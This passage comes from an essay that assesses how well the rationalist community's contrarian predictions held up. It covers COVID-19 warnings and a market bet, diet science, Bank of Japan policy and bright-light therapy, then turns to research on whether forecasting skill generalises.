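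Yarrow is right about the LessWrong website, which had only a handful of posts about the virus before 20 February. The number rose sharply only after the 27th, when share prices were already falling fast. But a search of LessWrong's posts misses Piper's articles and much of what members wrote on Twitter. Yarrow also compares the site with the most alarmed mainstream coverage. The *New York Times* ran about 85 articles on the virus in the first week of February, and very few of them said plainly that a pandemic was likely. The CDC was still describing the immediate risk to Americans as low.

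Some members prepared for the pandemic early but told hardly anyone. In *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson regretted that fear of looking foolish had kept him from warning his friends properly. Even if stocking up privately was sensible, it leaves no record, so the community can't claim much credit for it as forecasting.

Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, later credited the rationality community with convincing him that the United Kingdom had to change its policy. Yarrow's supporters reply that this shows whose blogs Cummings read, and that other people were saying the same things. They have a point, but a warning is more useful when it reaches someone powerful.

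The evidence suggests that some members were a week or two ahead of most educated Americans and slightly behind the best-informed epidemiologists. The warnings are hard to score more precisely because they rarely included probabilities. Falkovich did give one important figure, a death rate twenty times that of flu, based on 2% for the new virus and 0.1% for flu. Later studies estimated that, before vaccines, about 0.5% to 1% of infected people in rich countries died, so five to ten times would have been closer. That lower rate still justified everything he told his readers to do.

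### Betting on the crash

Wei Dai made the boldest bet. Around 10 February he bought options that would pay out if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was below 3,000 on 17 April, and would otherwise expire worthless. The index was then at about 3,350, so it had to fall by more than a tenth. He reported his progress in LessWrong's *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020). The market kept rising, which confused him, and at one point this had cut the options' value by 40%. Then the market crashed, and they were soon worth eight times what he had paid.

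Dai inferred from this how unlikely investors had thought such a crash was. Suppose an option cost $1 in early February and was worth $8 in the crash. Investors in February must have put the chance of things getting that bad at one in eight at most, or the option would have cost more. Dai said that for him this put "a final nail in the coffin" of the efficient-market hypothesis.

That conclusion is too strong, because events with a one-in-eight chance are common. Readers also heard about this bet because it won, and Dai acknowledged that other people would be right to discount it. The bet is somewhat better evidence than an anonymous winner's claim, since Dai had a record of profitable investments in cryptocurrency and domain names, but nobody has a full list of his bets.

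He acknowledged that he had been lucky. Options were cheap in early February because traders had grown used to central banks rescuing the market, which he hadn't known. He also hadn't predicted that Russia would refuse to join Saudi Arabia in cutting oil production, or that American officials would mishandle testing for the virus. He had visited Wuhan several times and his father was born there, so the news may have seemed more real to him than to other investors.

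At the peak, Dai's original options had gained 2,600% and a second set 5,200%. He paid more attention to epidemiology than to the government's response, and didn't sell enough before the Federal Reserve and Congress revived the market. He later said he had lost about 80% of his paper profits but still gained ten times his initial stake. This fits the movement of the index, which fell to 2,237 on 23 March and recovered to about 2,875 by the day the first options expired, so an option that would have paid 763 points at the bottom paid only about 125 at expiry.

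Few other members made much money. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter on 17 February how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic, and according to Econlib he made some money by buying shares at the market's low point in March. Falkovich sold 10% of his shares within a few per cent of the market's peak. This saved him about $3,400 for every $100,000 he had in shares, but only if he bought back in at the bottom, because prices had fully recovered by August. A member in Germany tried to bet on a fall but gave up when his bank told him to phone to unlock his account.

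### Forecasters and the cost of waiting for proof

Specialist forecasters did badly in the same weeks. On 20 February a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 cases by 20 March. The Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* notes that two weeks later they saw no reason to revise this. According to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), by 13 March they had raised it only to 13% and gave an 86% chance to a total between 100,000 and 200,000. The count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

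Time later presented this as a near miss, since the total left the predicted range only one day before the deadline, but simple arithmetic would have given a better forecast. On 12 March there were about 125,000 cases, of which some 81,000 were in China, where the outbreak had almost stopped. If the other 44,000 kept doubling every five days, they would reach 44,000 × 2^(8/5), or about 133,000, by 20 March. Adding China's cases gives about 214,000. A forecaster could reasonably have worried that a shortage of tests would hold the count down, but 13% was still too low. The forecasters' mistake doesn't count in the rationalists' favour, however, since Piper and Falkovich gave no probability to compare with theirs.

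Alexander drew a different lesson that April in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). He thought the scale of the pandemic had been very hard to predict in mid-February, and that journalists and officials had failed because they waited for proof before acting. If the chance of a disaster was even 10%, he argued, the headlines should have said so. Piper had predicted that the worst probably wouldn't happen, and was wrong, but her advice was right. Alexander gave himself a B−. He had started preparing half-heartedly in mid-February. *Coronavirus* (2020), which he posted on 2 March and labelled "very weak" in confidence, recommended that readers prepare too.

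Falkovich's argument works well for households but less well for governments. He estimated that a month's worth of dry food and disinfectant wipes cost about $100. At a 10% chance of disaster, that is a good purchase if the supplies would be worth more than $1,000 in a disaster, and people can eat the food even if none comes. But a government that acts on every 10% risk will raise nine false alarms for each real one, and closing cities costs far more than stocking up on food. Officials also remembered that critics had accused the World Health Organization of overreacting to swine flu in 2009.

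Alexander praised the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who had warned about COVID-19 in February and about Ebola in 2014. She had quoted an official projection of a million Ebola cases, but there were about 30,000. He didn't count this as a mistake, because she had only said that people should prepare. That is fair for one warning, but a writer whose false alarms never count as mistakes can't claim her other warnings as successful predictions.

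He also suggested that the people who did well gave a pandemic the same probability as the experts did but responded better to it. This may describe Piper, but it can't explain Dai's options, which were a good purchase only if a crash was more likely than their price implied.

### What members got wrong later

Some members' estimates were far too high. In February 2020, one LessWrong user called it plausible that 60 to 160 million people would die within about a year. When other users challenged him, he said he had meant only a 10% chance of more than 50 million deaths, which he then cut to 5%. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths over 2020 and 2021. His 5% may have been reasonable, but a reader of his original comment would have thought he was predicting several times the actual death toll.

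In April 2020 Alexander made twenty predictions about the pandemic, mostly about the situation at the end of the year. Two other LessWrong users, Zvi Mowshowitz and Bucky, answered the same questions. Alexander published the results in *Mantic Monday*, using a scoring rule that gives zero points to someone who answers 50% to everything and about 14 to someone who is certain and right every time. He and Bucky both scored below zero. Mowshowitz, who had seen Alexander's answers before giving his own, scored just above zero after a late change to the rules.

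The rule penalizes confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives probability *p* to what happens scores the natural logarithm of 2*p*. At 90%, a correct answer earns 0.59 points and a wrong one loses 1.61, so nearly three correct answers are needed to offset one mistake. All three men gave about 90% to the Bay Area's lockdown ending by November, and at least 80% to the presidential election being settled within a day. Alexander judged both wrong, though the others thought the lockdown question was ambiguous. Overall, the three did about as well as chance. Twenty questions are too few to measure anyone's calibration, and several depended on each other, but this is still the community's best pandemic test because the forecasters wrote down their probabilities in advance.

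Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher in the effective altruism movement, said in an interview that April that effective altruists had been well ahead of most non-experts in noticing the danger, but had then spoken about the details with far too much confidence. Several had worked out for themselves that a fatality rate is misleading when it includes patients who are still ill, which they could have found in a textbook. He thought the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of them in thinking through its options.

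Lewis also objected to their enthusiasm for cloth masks. He worried people would not wash them, and cited a trial in which health workers with cloth masks caught more infections than the control group, many of whom wore medical masks. A large trial in Bangladesh later found that handing out surgical masks and promoting their use cut symptomatic infections by about 11%. The effect of cloth masks was about 5%, too small to distinguish from chance. The bloggers were right to reject the official advice against masks in general, but the evidence for cloth masks was weak, as Lewis had argued.

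Many members also came to suspect that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, a claim that cannot yet be judged right or wrong. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* reports that its author would have bet on a leak at two to one, but changed his mind after reading a long debate about the evidence. Good Judgment (2024) reported that superforecasters gave a natural origin a 74% probability. The CIA said in January 2025 that a laboratory origin was more likely, but with low confidence.

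### Diet

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Yudkowsky listed diet, along with religion and cryonics, among the reasons it matters to find the contrarians who are right. He wrote that dietary scientists who ignored their own evidence had "killed millions" and condemned hundreds of millions more to obesity with high-fructose corn syrup. He said he took notice when the journalist Gary Taubes complained about a whole field. He did not include diet among the questions he considered certain, although his claim about the deaths reads as if he did.

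Taubes had argued in *Good Calories, Bad Calories* (2007) that overeating is a result of getting fat, and that nutritionists had mistaken it for the cause. On his theory, carbohydrates raise the level of insulin, a hormone that makes fat cells store fat. This leaves less fuel for the rest of the body, so people feel hungry and eat more. If he was right, people should lose more body fat by cutting calories from carbohydrates than by cutting the same number from dietary fat.

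This was reasonable to take seriously in 2009. The Women's Health Initiative had assigned nearly 49,000 women to either a low-fat diet or their usual one. After seven and a half years, the low-fat group weighed only 0.4 kg less and had no significant reduction in heart disease. In a 2007 trial of 311 women, those on the low-carbohydrate Atkins diet lost 4.7 kg in a year, compared with 2.2 kg for those on a very low-fat diet.

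In December 2013, Chris Hallquist argued in a LessWrong series, *Critiquing Gary Taubes*, that Taubes had misrepresented what mainstream nutritionists believed. One part addressed the charge that the US government had given absurd advice about sugar. The government's first dietary guidelines, in 1980, had in fact told Americans to avoid too much of it. The series is to the community's credit, since Hallquist used its own website to criticize a writer its founder had praised.

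The trials since then have mostly gone against Taubes. The best known is DIETFITS, which Christopher Gardner and colleagues at Stanford published in 2018. They assigned 609 overweight adults to a healthy low-fat or a healthy low-carbohydrate diet for twelve months. The low-fat group lost an average of 5.3 kg and the low-carbohydrate group 6.0 kg. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.7 kg difference ran from −0.2 to 1.6 kg, which is consistent with a small advantage for cutting carbohydrates but not a large one. Taubes's theory also suggests that people who produce more insulin should do better on the low-carbohydrate diet, but the researchers found no significant sign of this. The Nutrition Science Initiative, which Taubes co-founded to test such ideas, paid for part of the trial.

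Smaller experiments tested the mechanism directly. Kevin Hall and colleagues (2015) kept 19 obese adults in a hospital ward and cut about 800 calories a day from their food, all from either carbohydrate or fat. Over six days, the participants lost 53 grams of body fat a day with less carbohydrate and 89 grams with less fat. In 2021 Hall's team let 20 people eat as much as they liked. They ate about 690 fewer calories a day on a low-fat diet than on a very low-carbohydrate one, although their insulin levels were higher on the low-fat diet. These experiments lasted only days or weeks.

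Taubes's supporters can point to a longer trial. Cara Ebbeling and colleagues (2018) put 164 adults who had already lost weight on a high-, moderate- or low-carbohydrate diet. Those on the low-carbohydrate diet burned about 209 more calories a day than those on the high-carbohydrate diet. Hall disputed how the researchers measured this.

High-fructose corn syrup looks like a poor explanation for obesity. The kind in soft drinks is about 55% fructose, while ordinary sugar is 50%, so there was never much reason to single it out. Americans have also consumed less of it since about 1999, but the share of adults who are obese rose from about 30% to over 40% by 2018.

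Yudkowsky gave no date or probability, and he lost nothing but some reputation by approving of Taubes. He was partly right about the experts, whose confidence in low-fat diets had gone beyond the evidence. In 2015 the US dietary guidelines dropped their limit on cholesterol and advised people to get less than 10% of their calories from added sugar. But the later trials do not support his much larger claim that the scientists' own experiments had already refuted them and that he could tell who was right.

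### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when to trust one's own judgment over the experts'. One of its main examples is the Bank of Japan. Japanese prices had been flat or falling since the late 1990s, and Yudkowsky spent several years saying the bank should create more money. A friend told him the professionals surely knew better. Then the bank changed its policy and, according to Alexander's *Book Review*, "the Japanese economy instantly improved". Yudkowsky thought the old policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars.

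His explanation is that central bankers had little to gain from being right. Alexander illustrates this with invented scores. A banker who keeps money tight gets 10 points if the economy booms and none if it collapses. A banker who loosens also gets 10 points for a boom, but loses 10 for a collapse, because everyone will say the policy was reckless. If tight money has a 50% chance of producing a boom, it is worth 5 points on average, and the banker will prefer loose money only if its chance is above 75%. The banker would therefore keep money tight even if loosening it had a 70% chance of producing a boom.

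This is a good explanation of why officials are too cautious when they are unsure, but it doesn't explain why they would reject a policy that everyone could see was right. On Alexander's scores, a banker who is certain that loosening will work gets 10 points for loosening, so the bankers must have had doubts or other reasons not to loosen.

The view that Japanese monetary policy was too tight was contrarian only inside the Bank of Japan and among its defenders. Milton Friedman urged the bank to create more money in 1997, Paul Krugman argued in 1998 that it should promise higher inflation, and Ben Bernanke accused it of "self-induced paralysis" before he ran the Federal Reserve. Yudkowsky only had to decide which economists to believe, which is easier than reasoning better than they do, though still difficult for an amateur.

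Policy changed in early 2013, after Shinzo Abe won an election promising looser money. The Bank of Japan adopted a 2% inflation target, and its new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began buying government bonds on a very large scale. Japanese shares rose by more than half that year. Joshua Hausman and Johannes Wieland (2014) estimated that Abe's policies together added between 0.9 and 1.8 percentage points to economic growth in 2013, with monetary policy contributing up to one point. Unemployment fell from 4.3% in 2012 to 2.4% in 2018.

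The longer record is much less impressive. The economy grew by about 1% a year from 2013 to 2019, more slowly than in the five years before the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment had been falling just as quickly before Kuroda arrived. Inflation stayed well below 2% in almost every year until 2022, when rising import prices and a weak yen pushed it up. Masaaki Shirakawa, Kuroda's predecessor, has called the effects on growth and inflation modest, and thinks Japan's ageing population was a bigger problem.

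Supporters of the policy reasonably answer that the government's 2014 sales tax increase caused a sharp downturn, and that 1% growth is respectable when the working-age population is shrinking by about 1% a year. The bank's own review in December 2024 concluded that the policy had helped the economy but had done less than expected to raise people's expectations of inflation. Neither the bank nor Shirakawa was a neutral judge of the policy.

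"Trillions of dollars" is probably the weakest part of the claim. Japan's economy produces something like $5 trillion a year, so a policy that kept output 1% too low would cost $50 billion a year, or $1 trillion over twenty years. Losing several trillion in that time would require a shortfall of several per cent every year, and the recovery after 2013 doesn't look nearly large enough to suggest one.

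Yudkowsky was probably right that policy was too tight, and most economists outside Japan would now agree. He overstated the effect of loosening it. The book appeared four years after the policy changed and gives no odds that he had set beforehand, so it is better evidence of how he judged the result than of his foresight. He also had no obvious way to bet on his opinion, since buying Japanese shares would have made money only for someone who also predicted that politicians would force the bank to change course.

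### Brighter lights for winter depression

*Inadequate Equilibria* also describes how Yudkowsky treated his wife, Brienne, for seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. Doctors usually recommend a light box, a lamp that patients sit close to for about half an hour a day. Brienne's didn't work, and she had to spend three months of the year in the southern hemisphere. Yudkowsky noticed that light boxes are much dimmer than the sun, so he lit their home far more brightly, and reported that this cured her. He was astonished that researchers had apparently not tested something so obvious.

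Trying it was an excellent decision, because the bulbs were cheap, the risk was small, and her recovery in sunny places was a good reason to think that more light would help. But one recovery is weak evidence that the treatment works. Depression varies from year to year, and she may have felt better partly because she hoped the lighting her husband had rebuilt would help.

Researchers had also tried long exposures before. Norman Rosenthal and colleagues, who first described the disorder in 1984, gave patients about 2,500 lux (a measure of the light reaching a surface) for six hours a day. Later researchers moved to 10,000 lux for half an hour, largely because patients found it more convenient. Multiplying brightness by time, a crude measure of dose, gives 15,000 lux-hours a day for the original treatment and 5,000 for the modern one. This suggests that Yudkowsky had partly rediscovered an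 older approach.

*100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, a 2022 paper by Julia Sandkühler and colleagues, reported a randomised trial of the idea. For four weeks, some patients spent at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home, and the others spent thirty minutes a day in front of a standard 10,000-lux box. All 62 patients who started treatment completed the final assessment, and none reported a serious side effect. Both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts.

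The result doesn't support the claim that more light works much better for the average patient, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful advantage. With about thirty people in each group, it was likely to detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which would be large for two treatments that both work. It also had no placebo group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come from patients' expectations or the passing of winter.

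The room may not have been bright enough either. If 100,000 lumens fell evenly on the floor of a 20-square-metre room, the floor would receive 5,000 lux, half of what a light box delivers at close range. Within the bright-room group, patients with more light tended to improve more. The researchers had not planned this analysis as their main test, and people who set up brighter rooms may have differed in other ways, but the result is a good reason to run another trial with more light.

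The trial compared the two treatments in general, but a light box had already failed for Brienne. Yudkowsky could still be right about such patients. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people who had used a light box properly without success, then give half a much brighter room and the other half a dimmer one that still seemed like a plausible treatment.

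## Whether being right against the consensus is a general skill

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that some people have a general ability to tell when experts are wrong, and he suggested a way to find them. He thought he could see mistakes that most specialists had missed in nutrition, central banking and winter depression, which have little in common. Being right about one of these subjects would be a reason to trust him on another only if that general ability exists. Research on forecasters gives the idea some support, but it also shows how someone with poor judgment can build up an impressive list of successes.

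### The correct contrarian cluster

*The Correct Contrarian Cluster* begins with conspiracy theorists. Yudkowsky guessed that people who think explosives brought down the World Trade Center are more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, because both beliefs suit people who don't mind contradicting everyone else. He had no experiment to cite, and he wrote that if a survey showed that unusual opinions don't go together, then he was wrong and there was no general contrarian factor.

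Yudkowsky thought that being right against the majority was a separate trait. His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he is sure is true. It holds that every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. One person might accept it after learning enough physics and probability to see why its supporters call it the simplest theory. Another might accept it because it would be cool if Jesus were Batman in some other world. Yudkowsky expected the first person to be right about other things too, and the second to believe in homeopathy. Since both accept many-worlds, only their answers to other questions can tell them apart.

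He therefore proposed polling ten thousand educated people on many contrarian claims, including some he was unsure about. A few would be anchors, meaning questions whose answers he considered certain. He chose atheism, many-worlds and the impossibility of philosophical zombies, which are imaginary creatures physically identical to humans but with no inner experience. He would then pick out the people who agreed with him on all the anchors and see what else they believed more often than other contrarians did. If they were much more likely to believe in cold fusion, he would look into it more deeply. Similarly, he could phone a thousand economists and check whether those who firmly believed in many-worlds made different forecasts from the rest.

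This method is attractive because it doesn't require understanding cold fusion or economics. Yudkowsky still preferred to study the arguments, and wrote that such shortcuts "should be spice, not meat". He was even more doubtful about judging contrarians by their explanations of why the establishment was wrong. The main explanation that impressed him was that a field had ignored its own experiments for decades, and he pointed out that he couldn't use it to defend his views on AI.

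He also considered whether the search was worth the effort, since most true beliefs are already majority views. He thought it was, citing diet and cryonics among his reasons, but these will persuade only readers who already agree with him about those subjects.

### Choosing the anchors

The method works only if the anchors are true, and many-worlds is a strange thing to treat as certain. Its rivals mostly predict the same experimental results, so physicists can't simply test which is correct. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 researchers, about 15% preferred many-worlds. A college professor objected in the comments that he would never understand the mathematics, and that he should stay uncertain if many of the people who did understand it disagreed. Yudkowsky replied that an anchor has to be true but doesn't have to be obvious, and that how people arrive at the answer is their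 business. That describes an anchor fairly, but whoever runs the poll still has to know the answer, and if many-worlds is false, they will select people who share Yudkowsky's mistake.

The other two anchors, by contrast, are majority views among philosophers. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, about two-thirds favoured atheism and just over half thought zombies impossible. Anyone can get these answers by copying the specialists, without any talent for spotting their errors. Gram_Stone conceded in *Look for Lone Correct Contrarians* (2016) that atheism was no longer contrarian enough to be useful.

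Yudkowsky noticed that his anchors have more in common with each other than with dietary science. All three suit people who enjoy abstract argument and think that everything is physical. Such people may have no talent for judging whether a diet trial lasted long enough. He considered adding less certain anchors from other fields, such as the claim that Rorschach ink-blot tests don't work, but saw that a longer list is more likely to contain a mistake. If he were 95% sure of each anchor, and the errors were independent, there would be a 77% chance that five anchors were all correct, but only a 60% chance that ten were.

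Another difficulty is that once the anchors are published, people who want to look rational can learn the approved answers. When a reader pointed this out, Yudkowsky said that nobody should poll LessWrong's readers with those questions. He was right, so his method can't test the community he founded.

Gram_Stone tried this method informally. While looking for books on unusual gardening methods, he came across an Amazon reviewer who thought people exaggerate the dangers of nuclear power, took evolutionary psychology seriously and was interested in cryptocurrency. He emailed the reviewer to say there was a whole culture of such people. The reviewer replied within ten minutes and had already bought a collection of Yudkowsky's essays. Gram_Stone had found someone like-minded, but his only check on the reviewer's opinions was that he agreed with them. One commenter suggested that readers would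 gain more from people who were right but had very different interests.

### A general factor of correctness

Alexander stated the idea more carefully on Slate Star Codex (2015). People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. Alexander asked whether there is also a general factor of correctness. For example, most archaeologists once rejected the idea that people lived in the Americas before the Clovis culture of about 13,000 years ago, but most now accept it. An economist who believed it before most archaeologists did would have shown some skill at sorting good evidence from bad. Alexander suggested, only partly as a joke, taking that economist's investment advice.

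He saw that because experts are usually right, someone who always copies them would score very well on a simple test without showing any ability to beat the consensus. He proposed scoring only disagreements with the experts. A dissenter would gain a point for being right and lose one for being wrong, and people who never disagree would not get a score.

This rule is good at excluding easy points, but it scores long shots badly because it considers opinions without their probabilities. Suppose someone gives ten claims a 10% chance each, the experts give them 1%, and one comes true. Alexander's rule would give the dissenter one point and take away nine, although the dissenter's estimates were much better than the experts'.

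Alexander also wanted to separate correctness from intelligence and education. Readers had reminded him that Newton studied alchemy and that the chemist Linus Pauling recommended enormous doses of vitamin C. He suspected that people remember such cases because they are exceptions. Mathematical and verbal ability usually go together, for example, even though it is easy to think of a brilliant mathematician who is hopeless at languages.

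Some people may be wrong about everything. If a survey includes people who believe in Bigfoot, astrology and telepathy, respondents who get one answer right will tend to get others right, but that won't help anyone choose between two sensible economists. In *Harbingers of Failure*, Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2017) identified shoppers who systematically buy new products that flop. The more of a product these shoppers buy, the less likely it is to succeed. Consistently choosing failures seems to be a real trait, at least among shoppers, but this doesn't show that anyone can consistently choose successes.

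Finally, Alexander worried about confusing correctness with calibration, which people can improve with practice. If Alice gives the Greek economy a 90% chance of collapse and Bob gives it 80% on the same information, one of them seems to be slightly too confident or too cautious. If Bob gives it 10%, they seem to disagree about Greece. Alexander wasn't sure there was a real difference between these cases. But calibration isn't enough for foresight. If 5% of strange predictions come true, someone who gives each of them a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones will come true.

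His own data were thin. He made up a rough measure of calibration from the LessWrong survey and checked what it predicted:

| What went with better calibration | Size of correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Higher IQ | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| Stronger belief in global warming | 0.13 | 1.7% |
| Less support for the "human biodiversity" movement, which stresses genetic differences between races | 0.10 | 1.0% |
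| Stronger belief in a global catastrophe soon | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| More support for immigration | 0.06 | 0.4% |

The squared correlations in the last column are so small that no one could infer much from these results. If one member's calibration is a standard deviation better than another's, a correlation of 0.14 predicts an IQ gap of about two points. The immigration result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Alexander didn't say how many other questions he had tried.

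Even much stronger correlations would have been poor evidence for a correctness factor. Support for immigration depends partly on what people value, so it doesn't have a correct answer in the way a question about Clovis does. On global warming, the better-calibrated members agreed with the experts, which earns no credit under Alexander's own rule. He also mentioned an unpublished study in which poorly calibrated people were more likely to believe in the paranormal, but that may again show only that some people are wrong about many things.

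His commenters pointed out that people can be right by luck. Aristotle proposed a continent around the South Pole for bad reasons and was right. In 1814 the explorer Matthew Flinders said there was "no probability" of one, after ships had sailed further and further south without finding it. He was wrong, though he had far better evidence than Aristotle. Someone who scored only the outcome would prefer Aristotle's method. Scoring many questions would reduce this problem, since bad reasons rarely lead to the truth repeatedly.

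The number of people in a group who were right is weak evidence of skill if they all got their answers from the same source. One commenter pointed out that if the source is no better than a coin flip, there is a 50% chance that everyone is right and a 50% chance that everyone is wrong. LessWrong is exposed to this problem because its members read the same essays. If a thousand of them accept a claim because Yudkowsky argued for it, and it proves true, that is closer to one success than to a thousand.

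### What the forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence for a lasting skill comes from Philip Tetlock, whose superforecasters did poorly on early COVID-19 questions but have a strong record elsewhere. In his earlier research, though, he collected more than 80,000 political predictions from experts over two decades, and *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) reports that the predictions were about as accurate as chance. The experts most in demand made bolder predictions and were less accurate.

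Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as North Korea launching a new kind of missile. Each forecast received a Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely confident wrong one scores 2. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. The best superforecaster in the second year scored 0.14. On a yes-or-no question, that is the score for giving the correct answer a probability of about 74%.

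Superforecasters' accuracy lasted from year to year, which suggests more than luck. Alexander's *Book Review* of Tetlock's *Superforecasting* gives a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next, and about 70% of the superforecasters kept their status. A correlation of 0.65 means that one year's accuracy explains about 42% of the variance in the next year's, at least twenty times the share explained by any of Alexander's survey results. These figures may somewhat exaggerate how well natural talent lasts, because the project put its top performers into elite teams and teamwork made them more accurate. The average superforecaster had an IQ just under 115, higher than about 80% of people, and plenty of people with higher IQs forecast badly.

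Some evidence comes from outside politics. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid people to do a boring task under different incentives, then asked professors and students to predict how hard the people would work. In Alexander's account, *SSC Journal Club*, the experts were only slightly better than undergraduates. The forecasters also had to estimate the effect of a four-cent payment after seeing the effects of one cent and ten cents. Once the researchers knew how well someone did on this exercise, knowing whether they were an expert did little to help predict that person's accuracy.

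The same study's results are less encouraging for lone contrarians. Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, while the average of five undergraduates' guesses missed by 115 and the average of twenty by 95. Averaging independent guesses cancels some of the errors when they fall in different directions. People who trust their own judgment over everyone else's lose that benefit.

Tetlock's findings don't easily extend to the rationalists' most famous predictions. AI Impacts notes that the tournament's questions concerned geopolitical events months to a year ahead. Forecasts about nanotechnology covered a decade or more, and cryonics may need centuries. Confidence that suits one time horizon can be wrong for another. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes an analysis of economic forecasters who were too cautious about the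 next year but significantly overconfident one to two years ahead.

A tournament with hundreds of questions is also a poor test of who can foresee a rare disaster. A forecaster who misses the only catastrophe on the list can still finish near the top by doing well on the other questions. People who want to be warned of catastrophes may reasonably accept many false alarms, but a tournament would penalize a forecaster for raising them.

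In 2015 Alexander wanted to see superforecasters predict sports, business trends, global temperatures and what the next space probe would discover. He wrote that if they beat the specialists in all of these, he would start wondering how they voted. Comparing them with specialists in this way would be a good test of the general factor. But the habits that went with accuracy in the tournament included practicing, taking time, working in teams and starting from how often similar events happen. A forecaster can have all of these habits and still rarely disagree with the experts.

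Even if the skill exists, LessWrong may not have taught it to many people. In *The Craft And The Codex* (2018), Alexander admired Yudkowsky's early writing for anticipating Tetlock, but reported that many rationalists felt they had made the least progress in the art of rationality.

### Successful bold forecasts as a sign of poor judgment

A famous correct prediction can be a reason to trust someone less. Denrell and Fang (2010) reached this conclusion from a mathematical model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, then compared it with two laboratory experiments and the forecasts of professional economists.

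Suppose, to illustrate the model, that a new toy sells three times as well as a typical toy in a company's test, and that half of the variation in test sales is luck. A careful forecaster will go halfway back to the average and predict twice the typical sales, while one who overreacts will predict three times. The careful forecaster will usually be closer, but if the toy does sell three times as well, only the one who overreacted will have predicted it. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who use all the available information rarely predict extreme results, because such results are rare. Most extreme predictions therefore come from people who overreact, and so do many of the successful ones.

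*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that in the laboratory, people who made wild predictions that came true were on average the worst predictors, and others remembered them for their successes. In Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Denrell says the wild predictions came from people with a high tolerance for risk and nonconformity. Many rationalists would say this describes them.

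The field data came from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of about fifty economists, from July 2002 to July 2005. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme results were less accurate overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) missed by an average of 41.5% across all forecasts, compared with 17.4% for the others.

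Sung Won Sohn, the chief executive of a bank, came first in the survey for 2005. He had visited a company that couldn't make enough $250 jeans to meet demand, decided that people must have plenty of money, and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation when others expected both to weaken. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Keohane applies the lesson to Nouriel Roubini, the economist who became famous for predicting the financial crisis. In January 2009 Roubini said that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, and it ended the year just under $80. In March he said that the S&P 500 would fall below 600, and it finished above 1,115. He had still been right about the crisis, but investors who trusted these later forecasts because of his fame would have lost money.

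The study is too weak to support everything Denrell says about it. A reviewer on the finance blog Daily Speculations objected that three years of data is very little. The 20% threshold is also crude, because short-term American interest rates were around 1% for part of the period, and a forecast of 1.2% when the average was 1% would have counted as extreme. Denrell says the economists had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But the newspaper ranked them, and someone who repeats the average forecast will rarely come first out of 55, so some of the bold forecasts may have been attempts to win.

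Denrell told an interviewer that even two successful bold predictions are more likely a fluke than a sign of competence. This may be true of predicting interest rates, where everyone has similar information and luck matters a lot, but he accepts that success in sprinting is different because nobody reaches an Olympic final by luck. Contrarian predictions about technology probably fall somewhere between the two, and his data can't show where.

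The statistical point does not depend on his data, though. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, most of them close to zero. They compared an ideal forecaster, who made the best possible use of some advance information, with an extremist who had the same information but always added 2.5 to the resulting forecast. The ideal forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist missed by 1.16 and the ideal forecaster by 1.35, so the extremist would seem better to anyone who judged the two by those cases alone.

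Starting from a dramatic event and asking who predicted it can mislead, because someone who predicts disaster every year will always be among those who predicted this one. Lerch and colleagues show that sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem.

Early success can also make later success more likely. An investor who gets lucky once, for instance, has more money to invest next time and hears about better opportunities. Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that where early winners gain an advantage, the very highest performers may not be the most able.

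### Two forecasters and a thousand questions

The most accurate forecaster may not be the one who profits most, which makes it harder to say who has foresight. Imagine 1,000 yes-or-no questions about next year. The consensus answer to each is no, but for 50 the answer will turn out to be yes. Cara predicts yes on ten questions and is right about six. Dan predicts yes on 200 and is right about 25. Each bets one unit on every yes they predict, and a winning bet pays back either 20 or 5 units, including the stake.

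| | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises predicted | 10 | 200 |
| Correct | 6 | 25 |
| False alarms | 4 | 175 |
| Surprises missed | 44 | 25 |
| Total errors | 48 | 200 |
| Profit if a win pays back 20 | 110 | 300 |
| Profit if a win pays back 5 | 20 | −75 |

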